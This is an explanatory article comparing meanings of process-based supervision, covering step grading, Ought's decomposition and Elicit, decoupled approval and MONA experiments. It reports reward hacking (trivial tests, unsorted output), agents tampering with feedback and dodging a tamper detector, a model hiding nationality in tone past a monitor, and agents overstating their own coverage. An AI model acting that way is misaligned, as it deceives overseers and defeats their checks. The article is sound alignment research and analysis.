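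For anyone who wants to keep outcomes out of training, what a grade is computed from matters more than whether it covers one step or the whole answer. Suppose the assistant reviewing iron supplements gets step scores based on how often its continuations end with a satisfied user. A step that leaves out an awkward doubt about a study could score well, and finer feedback would then teach the assistant to mislead more efficiently. Farquhar and colleagues exclude labels like Math-Shepherd's from MONA for this reason, and reward hacking returned when they based approval on how episodes played out.

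Technical work also draws this distinction. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that a person evaluating intermediate steps could judge the steps themselves or rely on their outcomes. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) contrasts methods that derive step signals from outcomes with its own, which uses "a judgement of the step itself". Gadetsky and colleagues point out that some researchers use "PRM" for models that judge correctness and others use it for models that predict success, so the name alone does not show which kind a model is.

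Gadetsky and colleagues also show that automatic labels need not come from outcomes. They train a PRM without human step labels or known answers, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step. When they used this PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, reward hacking was rarer and milder than with a PRM trained on human step labels, but it still occurred. A model in training can therefore learn to exploit the judge's mistakes even when the labels don't depend on final answers.

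## What does it mean to build a system only from parts people understand?

In Ought's version of process-based supervision, designers split a large task until people can demonstrate and check every piece, then build the system from those pieces. This relies on small pieces being easier to judge than the whole task. For example, a person who can't judge a whole literature review may still be able to tell whether one paragraph describes a randomised trial.

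### Factored cognition

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who wrote Ought's post, call this splitting "factored cognition". They see the fundamental problem as turning long tasks into short ones that are "independently meaningful". If a short task makes sense alone, a person can do it, or grade someone else's attempt, without knowing the rest of the project.

In their procedure for the iron-supplement question, for example, the system clarifies the question, finds candidate papers, and keeps only those that meet every one of a fixed set of criteria. A paper must address this question or a closely related one, and its participants must be similar to the person asking. It must also be a randomised trial or a meta-analysis that pools several trials, with an acceptable risk of bias and no glaring criticisms.

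Some of these questions can be split again. Whether a trial was double-blind depends on whether the participants knew who was getting the placebo, and whether the researchers knew. Those answers depend on what particular paragraphs report. At the lowest level, a component reads one paragraph and decides whether it mentions a placebo. People can label many such paragraphs quickly and will rarely disagree.

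Ought would also let the system divide tasks as it runs, because dividing a task is itself a sub-task that people can demonstrate or judge. The designers therefore don't have to plan every split in advance.

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based systems, and sketch the same products at different points along it.

| Version | Question answering | Search engine |
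|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | One network learns to turn questions into answers | Developers tune the whole engine so that users rate its results highly |
| Process-based | Separate networks learn to write searches, pick out relevant extracts and summarise them, each from human demonstrations or feedback | Separate networks answer questions such as whether a page's author is an expert, following a process the designers laid out |
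| In between | Same parts, but the search network learns whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers | Same parts, but user ratings determine how much some considerations count |

Ought's example of the in-between version of question answering is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions. Its search queries were in plain English, so anyone could read them. But this kind of training reinforces queries that led to answers people rated highly, which might happen if the queries found persuasive sources instead of reliable ones. In the process-based version, training reinforces queries that people consider sensible for the question.

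### Why named parts are not enough

A system isn't process-based just because it can be drawn as a diagram with labelled boxes. Ought's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games or being given the rules. MuZero has three networks. One converts what the program observes into an internal state, another predicts how a move will change that state, and the third estimates how good a state is and which moves look promising.

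DeepMind trained all three networks together to choose winning moves and to be consistent with one another. So the second network may not be a model of the game that people could inspect separately, although it looks like one. The training doesn't require the internal state to record where the chess pieces are, only to contain numbers that the other networks can use. Stuhlmüller and Byun conclude that MuZero is just a few functions that are useful when chained together, despite their names.

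Tuning the whole chain at once can do the same thing to a system that starts out with meaningful parts, which is why Ought opposes it. A summariser might start passing on odd phrases that happen to help the next component. The score would go up, but "summariser" would no longer describe what the component does.

Unlike step grading, Ought's definition therefore restricts a system's design as well as its training. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to limit opaque computation, which is work done inside a network where people can't follow it. They also want to limit unreadable intermediate state, which is information the system carries from one stage to the next that people can't interpret.

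These limits are a matter of degree. Ought acknowledges that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, because training sets the numbers in each layer to whatever makes the whole network work well. Splitting a system into parts must therefore stop at components whose insides nobody understands. People can understand each component's role and the reasons to expect the component to fulfil it.

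### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes writes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that he first thought the idea just relabeled outcomes as process. He imagines an AI whose task is to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to detect obstacles. The AI thinks for a while, prints a proposed next step, carries it out, and then prints another. Overseers read some of the printouts and use their judgements to train the AI.

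Someone who reads only the printouts sees an orderly process but misses the stretch of hidden thinking that produced each one. Training favours whatever thinking leads to printouts that overseers like. Byrnes called the name "almost a shell game" and complained of "a sneaky equivocation between a plan and a hope". The developers' plan is to collect printouts and mark them, and the hope is that the printouts describe everything important that is going on. But an AI could spend the first stretch planning its escape, then print a message designed to win the reader's help.

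One reply is to keep each stretch of hidden computation too short for a model to devise and carry out a dangerous plan. A language model does a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, and Byrnes is open to the argument that this is too little for such a plan. Ought's version includes a limit of this kind, but Karnofsky's does not.

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought make a similar argument. They think a model is most likely to pursue unintended aims undetected if it can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to new branches of science that people can't follow. A component with little computation and memory has less room to hide such knowledge. They claim only that using such components lowers the risk.

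Byrnes accepts that small enough steps would remove his worry about a sudden betrayal, but he doubts that an AI limited to such steps could "really get much useful stuff done". An hour of brainstorming with a large scratchpad worries him more than GPT-4 computing one token, which worries him more than the much smaller GPT-2 doing the same. He can't say where on this scale the danger begins. He sets Ought's version aside in his main evaluation and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

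The disagreement is partly about whether many weak components can do the work of a strong one. Screening papers for randomised trials probably doesn't need any component capable of scheming. Deciding which drug to develop next is harder to split among weak components, because someone or something has to weigh all the evidence together.

### Does decomposition make written reasoning more faithful?

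Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. If splitting a task into parts makes the reasoning more faithful, that gives us a practical way to achieve part of what Byrnes hopes for. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does. They ran the test at Anthropic with a model related to Claude 1.3, using 1,200 questions from four datasets, all with a fixed choice of answers.

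One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned freely and then answered. With a second method, it wrote sub-questions, such as when each band formed, and answered them in one continuous text.

The third method, factored decomposition, came closest to Ought's idea. The model listed sub-questions, and the researchers gave each one to a fresh copy of the model without including the original question. They returned the answers to the first model, which could revise its list and ask more. When it had enough information, it combined the answers into a final one.

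To test whether the model relied on its reasoning, the researchers planted a mistake in one step, had the model rewrite the later steps to follow from it, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also tested for hidden influences by adding a user remark that suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
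|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after seeing examples | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

In the two tests, writing sub-questions and answering them separately helped in different ways. Writing sub-questions made the model rely much more on its reasoning, even when it answered them in the same text. But this single-text format also made the model more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion, and the researchers never found that suggestion mentioned in the reasoning. Only answering the sub-questions separately reduced the suggestion's influence, presumably because the copies of the model that answered them hadn't seen it. Some influence remained. The suggestion could still affect the model when it chose the sub-questions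 and when it combined the answers, because it saw the original question at both steps.

Separation also lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with chain of thought. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no answer, and repeated it. In another test of hidden influence, where the correct answer to every example was "A", the three methods that used reasoning hardly differed.

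Radhakrishnan and colleagues couldn't observe the model's internal reasoning, so these tests are indirect. They also tested only part of Ought's proposal. They gave one general-purpose model instructions and examples for every role, instead of training a separate component for each sub-task. The results support keeping irrelevant information away from each component, but they can't show what happens inside a component while it works.

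Researchers still cite decomposition as a way to get more faithful reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of newer models trained to reason at length, restates the 2023 finding, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) lists answering sub-problems separately as one approach. But the advantage may have changed since 2023. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models but still sometimes unfaithful, and studies can reach contradictory conclusions because they use different tests and models.

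### What became of Elicit

Ought tried to put its proposal into practice with Elicit, its research assistant. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had turned Elicit into a separate company and moved most of its staff there. Paul Christiano, whose ideas had inspired the original post, was one of the three directors who approved the sale of Ought's intellectual property to the new company. The following month, Elicit described its product as "built using process supervision".

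Elicit later added a fixed procedure for systematic reviews, similar to the iron-supplement one, in which the software searches for papers, screens them, extracts data and writes a report. Customers can still use this procedure, but in December 2025 Elicit introduced a more flexible agent that turns a request into a "systematic program" and runs it (Elicit, 2025). The agent has since become Elicit's main entry point.

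Stuhlmüller and Byun explained the design in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview. Their team created a small programming language with commands for jobs such as screening papers and extracting data. A language model writes a program in this language, and ordinary software runs it, calling other models for each job. Byun said this lets Elicit guarantee that document 9,999 gets the same treatment as document five.

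In a test Stuhlmüller described, his team asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When asked how many papers they had analysed, the agents typically admitted that they hadn't done all 100. He blames training that rewards convincing output, since a report can look fine without covering all the papers it claims to cover. The evidence is anecdotal and he sells a competing product, but a fixed program can prevent the failure he describes. If the program requires data from every paper, the software makes a separate call for each.

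The guarantee covers only which calls the software makes. A model may still misread a paper during a call, and another opaque model wrote the program. Byrnes's objection therefore applies to each call and to the program itself.

The components also differ from those Ought had in mind. Elicit still does some fine-tuning, mainly to make large jobs more efficient, but it relies on general-purpose models from other companies. Stuhlmüller said in the interview that "all the models are outcome trained". A year earlier, Elicit's *Against RL* had argued that reinforcement learning tends to make reasoning less transparent, citing a DeepSeek model whose written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The post suggested that the system as a whole could learn instead, while its component models stayed unchanged.

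Experience also changed how the founders think about checking. Around 2021, Ought built a tool called ICE to display the steps in a language model's work. Byun said in the interview that reading every step in order was inefficient and didn't scale. She now wants more independent checks, such as testing how much a conclusion changes when an input changes. A reader of Ought's post had raised a related doubt in 2022, arguing that a program with thousands of understandable lines can be harder to predict than a network trained for one known outcome.

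Stuhlmüller would like results to come with "certificates of reasoning", evidence that lets people check the reasoning even if nobody supervised the process. A mathematical proof does this, but he considers the idea very underdeveloped in less formal fields. Elicit has built a benchmark that evaluates the reasoning behind advice on drug development. Elicit's agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max. These scores are useful evidence about the quality of the advice, but an agent could score well without having any parts that people understand.

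### Agents with separate roles

In the interview, Stuhlmüller described a common arrangement in which a capable model acts as the orchestrator and hands simpler jobs to other agents, which can use smaller models. People can understand these roles, and they can often see what the agents do even when the developer hides their chains of thought. For example, if the record shows that an agent never opened a paper's methods section, a reader knows not to trust its assessment of the methods.

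Such a system meets only part of Ought's standard if a model trained end to end fills each role. Each job makes sense on its own, and the agents may exchange readable text. But the models weren't trained on demonstrations or feedback for those particular jobs, and the orchestrator may do a lot of hidden computation before it assigns any work.

Eric Drexler proposed a collection of AI services, each with a clear role but itself outcome-based. Ought's post describes this proposal as somewhere between process and outcomes. Today's teams of agents fit the same description, although the smaller and more specialised their models are, the closer they come to the process-based end.

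Further training can make the agents' messages harder for people to understand. Messages between separately trained models have to make sense to models that learned from ordinary language. If developers then reward the whole team for its final result, the messages only have to help the team score well. The orchestrator's plan could gradually become a private code as hard to interpret as MuZero's internal state, even if developers still label it "plan" in the system diagram.

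## What does it mean to train without using outcomes at all?

Training without outcomes must meet two conditions. Trainers can't score an action by its consequences, and the scores of later actions can't reinforce or discourage earlier actions. Researchers arrived at these conditions gradually, and some of their proposals meet one better than the other.

### Rating actions in advance

Paul Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* explains the idea through a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur takes whichever action he expects Hugh would rate most highly after long thought. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything in practice, because Arthur only predicts his ratings. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second.

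When Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would consider good, which may not be the moves that win. His play is limited by whichever player has the weaker judgement. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead rate much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to explore next. Many small decisions that Hugh understands might add up to better chess than Hugh could play himself.

In exchange for this limit, Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work half-heartedly, and people will soon notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem and keep pursuing that goal.

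The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, a needless detour and a fatal fall both get 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests that Hugh either approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or penalise a wrong crossing far more than excessive caution.

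Christiano was less strict about outcomes than later researchers. He lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources the imagined Hugh might use, and in one version Hugh can enter ratings for past actions. If Hugh has seen how an action turned out, he may reward it because it succeeded, even if he doesn't understand how. Later proposals exclude hindsight for this reason.

### When an action can change its own score

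Even if the overseer ignores results, the agent may be able to interfere with the overseer's rating before it reaches the training program. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls this tampering. Suppose an agent can press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating the program records next. The overseer would give useful work a 1 and pressing the button a 0. If the program records the rating after the action, useful work scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so training favours the button.

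The overseer could prevent this by rating each proposed action before the agent takes it, but then a person would have to respond at every step. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without making the agent wait. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the model. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other, called the query. Training then changes only how likely the model is to choose the query.

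If the agent presses the button half the time, every rating rises by 5 on average, whatever the query is about. Queries about useful work then average 6 and queries about pressing the button average 5, so useful work is still rated higher.

For one version of the method, Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the average training update. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query. It does not cover an agent that can raise some queries' ratings more than others, and the researchers acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate the assumption.

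They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stored feedback in the positions of blocks, which the agent could push. The ranges in the table cover two learning algorithms.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic training on approval of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
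| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with tamper-proof rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic optimization, in which only an action's own score can strengthen or weaken it, prevented most of the tampering. Agents trained this way didn't go looking for the blocks, but they exploited any they came across while collecting apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The last row suggests that agents sometimes disturb the blocks by accident, since the agent in that row had nothing to gain from moving them.

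The researchers also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty whenever a trained detector flagged tampering. The agent learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

The overseer in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true, tamper-proof rewards. The results therefore show that good approval can reach an agent safely, but not that people could provide approval of that quality.

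### Thinking, acting and repeating

Holden Karnofsky applies the same principle to an AI that carries out long projects in a loop of thinking, acting and repeating. In his collected forum comments, *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he adds that each spell of thinking has a time limit and that most steps go ahead without review. Occasionally, the overseers have the AI generate several alternative next steps, examine its reasoning, and train it towards the alternative they like best. They rate the alternatives "without knowing how they will turn out".

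*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes's reconstruction of the scheme, describes training in which each rating affects only the thinking since the previous step. Suppose that on Wednesday the AI lies to a supplier to get a price list, and on Thursday it uses the list to propose a better design. A high rating for the proposal reinforces Thursday's thinking but not Wednesday's lie. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the rating would reinforce the lie as well.

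This protection fails if the AI can act on the world while it is still thinking. Byrnes gave Karnofsky the example of an AI with unrestricted internet access that is looking for ways to make a cheaper lidar sensor. It hacks into a website, reads a textbook on reducing manufacturing costs, and then proposes an impressive first step. The overseers see only the proposal and rate it highly, so training reinforces everything that led to it, including the hacking.

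Karnofsky replied that the AI could be restricted, for example by having no browser, while it generates alternatives for a review, and act freely at other times. Byrnes's version confines the AI whenever it is thinking, though it can read a stored copy of the internet. Karnofsky said this account sounded right and suggested only simplifications.

Even with confinement, Byrnes worries about what an AI would learn from many long, private sessions of thinking. If it has an hour to produce a proposal that overseers will like, it benefits from setting subgoals, inventing new strategies, noticing gaps in its knowledge, and working out how the overseers will react. The ratings reinforce whichever of these habits lead to good proposals. An AI would need much the same skills to use a proposal as the first step in a harmful plan.

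### What MONA maximizes

Farquhar and colleagues turned this approach into a formal training objective and tested it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action is the one that maximizes

r₀ + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the actions that follow. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, can give distant rewards less weight. E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. MONA replaces this whole second part with a judgement:

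rᴵ + rᴬ

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward for the action. The second, rᴬ, is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't appear in the formula, so any foresight that training is meant to teach has to come from the overseer.

MONA is not always strictly outcome-free, because its first term, the immediate reward, can be a real result, such as whether a program runs. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a co-author also recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the direct result of each action, to avoid simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link.

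How much MONA excludes therefore depends on how much the trainers count as one step. If a step covered an entire project, its immediate reward could be the project's final result.

The paper's main theorem is about what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning anything it could influence to raise the quantity it is maximizing. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every state and reward from then until the task ends. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the next state and the immediate reward and approval for its action.

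The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to maximize. MONA doesn't train the agent to maximize later rewards, so no such path runs through later states. If the overseer calculated approval from later states, there would be such a path and the theorem would no longer hold.

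Even when it holds, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater think an action will work out well. Byrnes expects the explanations an AI writes for its overseers to become gradually more manipulative. But he accepts Karnofsky's argument that making proposals look better than they are is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control.

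### Incentives and goals

The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained model may pursue something else. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that fits the training signal but leads to different behaviour in new situations. Byrnes considers this a serious problem for outcome-free training.

He argues that because overseers care about the future when they rate an action, the AI has to form expectations about the future to predict their ratings. It may then come to want some futures more than others. Training will strengthen those wants as long as acting on them also earns approval. In an unfamiliar situation, what the AI wants might conflict with what earns approval, and a capable AI could act on its own wants before training could correct it. Karnofsky agrees that this could happen, but thinks it noticeably less likely than trouble from directly rewarding unintended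 outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related concern, which they trace largely to Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled approval paper. While choosing an action, a model might reason about its own goals and take a step that commits its future selves to pursuing them. MONA doesn't reward this, but training might select, for other reasons, a kind of model that does it anyway. They don't think this has to happen, but they consider the concern reasonable.

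A model could also reach a multi-step reward hack by accident, if every step towards it looked good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say MONA comes with no guarantees, but they argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one through training.

### The two conditions in numbers

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests that it passes. The model can write thorough tests or easy ones.

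| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Score for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The grader gives the thorough tests a slightly higher score, 0.9 against 0.8, but the easy tests are much simpler to pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting compares the totals of the test and program scores, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. Myopic optimization trains the test-writing step on the test scores alone, so it teaches the model to write thorough ones. Both methods use the same grades and differ only in whether the program's score counts towards training the earlier step.

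Suppose the trainers keep the myopic optimization but change how they calculate approval. They let the model finish the task after writing the tests, then use the sum of both scores as the approval for the tests. Approval is then 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for easy ones, so training favors easy tests again. The training algorithm still passes no credit backward, but the overseer does so by including the later score in the approval for the tests.

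A reader of the blog post asked whether MONA just meant using process-based feedback and no outcome-based feedback. A co-author replied that it also meant "don't propagate rewards backwards in time", which he called "a semi-orthogonal axis", meaning that the two choices are mostly independent.

They are not fully independent because the grade for a later step depends on the situation that earlier steps created. A grader might judge the program only by reading it, but the tests would still have shaped that program. If the program's grade also counts towards training the test-writing step, the tests' effect on the program influences how that step is reinforced. Grading every step carefully can't prevent this once credit passes backward.

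Judging in advance can also fail if the overseer predicts the wrong thing. A good forecaster estimating the total score would give the easy tests about 1.8, without anyone carrying out the task. Farquhar and colleagues describe this risk for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Traders might notice a reward hack and correctly bet that it will score well, and an overseer who trusted the market would then approve it. To avoid this, approval has to depend on whether the action serves the overseer's real aims, and an accurate forecast of the measured score may not show that.

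### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues ran a full version of this example with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, using 649 simple Python problems for training and 500 for evaluation. In the first step, the model wrote ten tests for a problem. Another language model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests together covered the whole problem. In the second step, the model wrote a program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

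The researchers trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. MONA used the grade for the tests as its approval, so both methods had the same feedback and the comparison isolates the effect of passing credit backward. The experiment doesn't test training without results, because in both groups the model learned to write programs using the results of running them.

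Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the feedback used in training, but the MONA models wrote better programs, as measured by tests the researchers had kept separate.

For example, after about 500 training steps, both models had to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA model wrote a program that sorts the list.

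Signs of this appeared earlier in training. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty text. The MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and blank spaces. Both models still made mistakes in their tests' expected answers.

MONA models also tried writing easy tests during training, so a failure to discover the reward hack doesn't explain why they avoided it. Easy tests brought no extra reward for the test-writing step, because the program's score didn't count towards that step.

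The researchers designed the experiment to make reward hacking likely and easy to see. The grade for the tests counted for only a tenth as much as the program's score, so ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded making the program easy to write much more than writing good tests. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The results show that the mechanism works in a two-step task, but not how often the problem arises in ordinary training.

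In two other environments, ordinary reinforcement learning also led to multi-step reward hacking, and MONA again prevented it. The team left another environment out of the main comparison because ordinary reinforcement learning didn't produce the expected hack there.

In one environment, the researchers also based approval on what happened when a frozen model, which no longer learned, finished the task. Reward hacking returned because the model in training learned to steer the frozen model, even though it could no longer gain by cooperating with its own later steps.

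MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step, such as a chatbot flattering its user in a single reply. In the programming task, some models wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, because a separate rule for every test takes a lot of code.

The researchers argue that single steps are easier to check and can do less harm, as long as trainers keep them small enough. They acknowledge that it may be hard to know how small the steps must be for a very capable AI.

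### How much approval may depend on results

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways overseers can form approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. Their main experiments used the second.

| How the overseer forms approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects good actions that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | May misjudge the action |
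| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | The predictor may favour a hack that it expects to score well |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Gives almost the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Plays the task out in reality and adds up the rewards | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

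To keep its safety benefit, outcome-free training has to exclude results that the overseer observes in a simulator, as well as those observed in the world. A literal reading of "outcome-free" would allow simulated results because they are not real-world outcomes, but a model can learn to exploit a simulated score much as it would exploit a real one.

Trainers can relax the other condition too, by letting credit pass back over a limited number of steps. In a small simulated world, the researchers found that a longer limit tended to improve performance but made reward hacking more common. The limit could be longer when hacks needed more steps, but in practice nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest harmful hack will take.

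How well a MONA agent performs depends on how much the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible behaviour according to the task's rewards. If approval instead measures how well an expert would do from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent would struggle to learn something like move 37, a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo, because it looked like a blunder to top players and an overseer would have rated it poorly.

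Byrnes expects the disadvantage to be much larger for ambitious projects. He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't distinguish it from thousands of similar but useless ones. The AI only has to propose something that looks good, so the overseer must be able to recognise what would actually help the project. In the worst case, a proper review would take nearly as much work as the project itself.

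Follow-up work has started to test imperfect approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses one of the original environments, a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole and can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original team's published data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. MONA agents never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time, but their approval came from a perfect overseer that knew the intended solution.

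Heath replaced this overseer with two trained models, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it mostly failed at the task, behaving as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath had trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have needed more training. The lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned how to cheat either.

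## Can a training method satisfy one meaning and fail the others?

Yes, and most of the methods described so far do. The three meanings involve decisions that can be made independently. Step grading is about what the trainers mark, human-understandable decomposition is about how the system is built, and outcome-free training is about what information goes into the training signal.

### Four questions to ask about a method

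1. Does anyone or anything judge the intermediate steps, and by what standard?
2. Do people understand what happens between the visible steps?
3. Does any observed result enter the training signal?
4. Can a later reward change the credit that an earlier step gets?

A method counts as step grading if something judges whether the steps themselves are sound. It counts as human-understandable decomposition if people know what each part does and why they should expect it to do that. It counts as outcome-free training only if the answer to both of the last two questions is no.

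The answers depend on what counts as a step. Uesato and colleagues count each line of a maths solution as a step, while Farquhar and colleagues say a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. A ten-line solution that is checked only at the end therefore has ten steps under the first definition and one under the second. Under the second definition, there is no earlier step to receive credit, so ordinary training on final answers looks myopic.

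The unit in the table below depends on the method and can be a line of working, a component's output or a proposal. The table counts a check of the final answer as a result, although Karnofsky would count only what happens after somebody acts on the answer.

### Eight methods compared

| Method | Steps judged? | Work between steps understood? | Results in the signal? | Later rewards affect earlier steps? | What it satisfies, and why |
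|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human working | No | No | No | No | Outcome-free training. The model copies people's steps, but nobody marks its own. |
| Selection by a PRM | Yes, for correctness | No | Not if people supply the labels | No | Step grading. The model that writes the solutions learns nothing from the marks, so the rule about outcomes has nothing to apply to. |
| Training with a PRM that learned from human labels, each step its own episode | Yes, for correctness | No | Only indirectly | No | Step grading and, very nearly, outcome-free training. Final answers helped to prepare DeepMind's PRM, but people supplied the step labels. |
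| Automatic step labels inside ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes, by the chance of a right answer | No | Yes | Yes | None, strictly. Every step gets a score, but the score measures results. |
| Pipeline of separately trained sub-tasks | Yes, if people give feedback on each | Yes, down to the level of components | No | No | All three, if people grade every component's output. If the components only copy demonstrations, there is no step grading. |
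| The same pipeline, with search queries learned from final ratings | All except the queries | Partly | Yes | Yes | Part of human-understandable decomposition. People can read the queries, but training favours whichever ones lead to high ratings. |
| Approval of a proposal after hours of unreadable thinking | Only the proposal | No | No | No | Outcome-free training. It is also step grading if a whole proposal counts as one step. |
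| Final-answer training with readable working | No | No | Yes | Yes | None. A right answer reinforces every line before it, including the wrong ones. |

The remaining combinations are easy to construct. A method has step grading alone if people mark each step and trainers use the marks in ordinary reinforcement learning on one large network. For decomposition alone, a pipeline could include a component that predicts which papers journals will retract. People understand its job and train it separately, but it learns entirely from which papers are later retracted. A method combines step grading and decomposition without being outcome-free if trainers mark every component in a pipeline and add the marks of later components to the credit of earlier ones. Since every combination is possible, none of the three meanings implies another.

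### When people can read a step but not understand it

The question about understanding is the easiest to get wrong, because a step can be readable and have an obvious purpose while also doing something else. Farquhar and colleagues created such a case with invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only the rewritten version. In the data, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did.

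Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, yet they made better decisions than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these models did much worse. The rewritten text conveyed nationality through its tone. In one example, the model wrote that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but for an English applicant with the same finances, it stressed how little disposable income was left. With the same monitor and the same reward for good decisions, MONA models scored about 70%, and their decisions did not depend on nationality.

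The design has a graded step and two stages with clear purposes. Passing the training signal back from the loan decision gave the rewriting stage a second purpose that isn't visible in the design. Ought had predicted this kind of change in pipelines that developers tune as a whole.

The monitor may have contributed little to the model's apparent good behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still avoided mentioning nationality openly and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. So when a step grader finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the grader shaped the behaviour.

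### Related distinctions that don't match

Uesato and colleagues discuss three familiar distinctions that overlap with the one between process and outcomes without matching it.

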